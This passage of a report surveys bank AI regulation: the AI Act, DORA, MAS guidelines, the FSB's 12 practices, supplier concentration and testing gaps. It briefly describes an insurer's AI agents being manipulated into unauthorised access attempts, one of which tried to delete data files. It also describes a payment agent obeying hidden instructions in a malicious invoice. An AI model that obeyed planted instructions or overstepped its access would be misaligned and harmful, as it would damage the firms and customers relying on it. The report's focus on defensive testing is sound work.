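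Article 15 covers few of a bank's systems. The high-risk list includes models that assess individuals' creditworthiness and those that price life and health insurance. It explicitly excludes AI that detects financial fraud, and it doesn't include models that score only companies. Article 15 would not normally cover the fraud score, the florist loan model or the payment agent from the earlier examples, but it would cover a model for personal loans. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the bank if it builds the model or the vendor if the bank buys it.

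These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Lenders therefore have more time, but a model they design now may well still be in use when the duties start.

### Singapore's paper and draft guidelines

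The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published an information paper on the cyber risks of generative AI in July 2024. It covers attacks made with AI, such as deepfakes, phishing and malware, as well as data leaks from a firm's own AI and manipulation of its models. The paper suggests countermeasures but imposes no duties. MAS imposes duties through binding notices, which require a bank to tell MAS about a serious technology incident within an hour of discovering it.

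In November 2025 MAS proposed broader guidelines on AI risk, which cover generative AI and agents, and took comments until 31 January 2026. Under the draft, firms would identify where they use AI, keep an inventory, rate each use by its importance and apply controls in proportion. MAS proposed a 12-month transition period starting when it issues the final version, so the draft created no duty.

A firm can't be fined merely for departing from MAS guidelines, but MAS can take the departure into account when it assesses the firm's risk. The US agencies, by contrast, have ruled out criticizing a firm solely for not complying with their model risk guidance.

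### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The FSB (2026) took comments on its draft from 10 June to 22 July and asked, among other things, whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI. The FSB's list of responses (2026) includes the Cyber Risk Institute, FINOS, the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks.

The final report, published on 15 October, sets out 12 practices. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the Board added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. Four practices concern the whole organisation: strategy, accountability, risk management and adaptability. The other eight cover the life cycle of an AI system, from risk assessment and the choice of technology to human oversight, cyber security and suppliers. The practices are still voluntary, and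 a firm can adapt them to its size and risks.

The report also supports testing with the case of a large life insurer, whose tests found that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. One insurer's tests can't establish how common such weaknesses are, but they show that the problem arises in a financial firm's own agents as well as in academic experiments.

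### Inventories, attack tests and suppliers

A firm that operates in several countries needs to know whether it must list its AI systems, whether it must test them against attack, and what it must obtain from suppliers.

| Source | Inventory of AI systems | Tests against attack | From suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | Common practice but not required; generative AI excluded | Validation, with no mention of attacks | An understanding of the model's design, data and performance |
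| OCC framework for examiners | Optional; can record each system's owner, limits and autonomy | Optional; rigour can depend on how much the use matters | No binding terms |
| New York's Part 500 and letter | Binding for technology assets; the letter advises identifying those that use AI | Binding yearly penetration test, not specific to AI | Binding checks on suppliers' security; the letter suggests extra contract terms for AI |
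| DORA | Binding for technology assets and supplier contracts, with no separate AI list | Binding yearly tests of systems behind critical functions; advanced tests for selected firms | Binding contract terms, with audit rights and exit plans for critical functions |
| AI Act | No firm-wide list; providers register most high-risk systems | Binding resistance to named attacks for high-risk systems, with no set test | Information and technical access that the provider needs to comply |
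| Singapore's draft guidelines | Expected | Evaluation and testing in proportion to risk | Controls on third-party AI |
| FSB practices | Recommended records of AI use | Recommended as part of cyber security | Recommended review of transparency, data quality and continuity |

The AI Act is the only binding text that lists attacks on models, but it covers few of a bank's systems. DORA covers nearly all of them, though its requirements are so general that a conventional penetration test could satisfy them even if nobody sent the bank's AI payment agent a malicious invoice. To find out whether the agent was safe, an inspector would have to ask which attacks the testers tried.

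A general technology inventory can also miss AI. Suppose a vendor adds an AI assistant to document software that a bank already uses. The register's entry for the software is still correct, but it doesn't show that a language model can now read the bank's contracts. The bank could fix this by asking vendors each year which of their products use AI, and by requiring notice before a vendor switches on a new AI feature.

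Duties concerning suppliers are the hardest to meet in practice. The US agencies acknowledge in the Federal Reserve's guidance that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still describe validating vendors' products as important. A bank using a vendor's large language model usually has to rely on its own tests and whatever contract terms it can negotiate.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

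Even a bank that met every requirement in the table would share its suppliers with other banks, since most of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models.

Suppose 20 banks each face a 1% chance a year that a failure at a model supplier will stop their assistants. If each bank has a different supplier and the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks lose their assistants in the same year is about one in 730,000. If all 20 use the same supplier, the chance that all 20 lose their assistants together is 1%. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so its risk assessment would not show the difference.

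A backup supplier helps one bank more than it helps the whole sector. Imagine three suppliers that each serve 100 banks and have 20% spare capacity. If one fails, the other two can together take on only 40 of its customers, so the backup plans of the other 60 banks don't work. Two suppliers may also rent computers from the same cloud company. Banks that switch also have to retest their agents.

DORA requires a firm to consider this kind of concentration before it signs a contract for a critical function, but a firm can see only its own contracts. Supervisors can combine the contract registers of many firms. EU authorities used these registers to designate 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025, including large cloud companies, and now oversee those suppliers directly. The UK's regime for critical third parties has a similar purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the EU's list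 or among the UK's first four names, but both lists include cloud companies through which banks can buy access to AI models.

Direct oversight can make a supplier more reliable, but it doesn't give the bank an alternative supplier. For essential work, the safest backup may be a simpler one that the bank controls, such as an older fraud model or staff who can still process invoices by hand. According to DIGIT, the FSB also warned about workforce deskilling, which would gradually make manual processing unavailable as a backup unless staff practise it.

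### The debate over AI-specific rules

Many supervisors believe they can manage with the rules they have. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that although recent federal guidance stopped short of rules for AI, examiners already have tools to make sure banks' systems operate safely. The OCC's refusal to treat AI as a separate risk category and New York's letter rest on similar reasoning.

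Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, worries more about excessive supervision. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she favors lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI. This is reasonable for a tool that drafts internal memos, provided the bank reassesses the tool if someone connects it to the payment system.

In 2025 the UK's FCA said it didn't plan extra rules for AI. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the UK authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach and called for clearer guidance and AI-specific stress tests. The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published later in 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice instead of new rules. The examples come partly from the FCA's supervisory work and firms' live tests.

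EU legislators went furthest toward detailed rules by writing attacks on models into the AI Act. Their main argument is that general duties don't tell a firm which new weaknesses to look for. DORA's wording partly supports them, since a bank can satisfy a general testing duty without ever testing its model. But the AI Act also shows the drawbacks of detailed rules. Legislators had to postpone its high-risk duties before they began to apply, and its list of attacks predates most banks' use of agents.

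In the US, part of the dispute is about enforcement. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks. New rules wouldn't address this concern, because an examiner who finds that a payment agent obeys hidden instructions must be able to demand a repair before the bank loses money, whether or not the relevant rule mentions AI.

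Existing rules probably suffice for access rights, incident reports and supplier contracts, where AI needs much the same controls as other software. They are weakest on testing. Supervisors could close most of that gap by adding one requirement to their existing testing rules. Before an AI system could move money, decide on credit or change customers' records, the firm would have to try to manipulate it through every input an outsider can reach, and repeat the attempt after each major change. The rule wouldn't specify particular attacks, so it wouldn't go out of date when attackers change methods. Small firms that buy their AI could share much of the cost by testing a vendor's product together.
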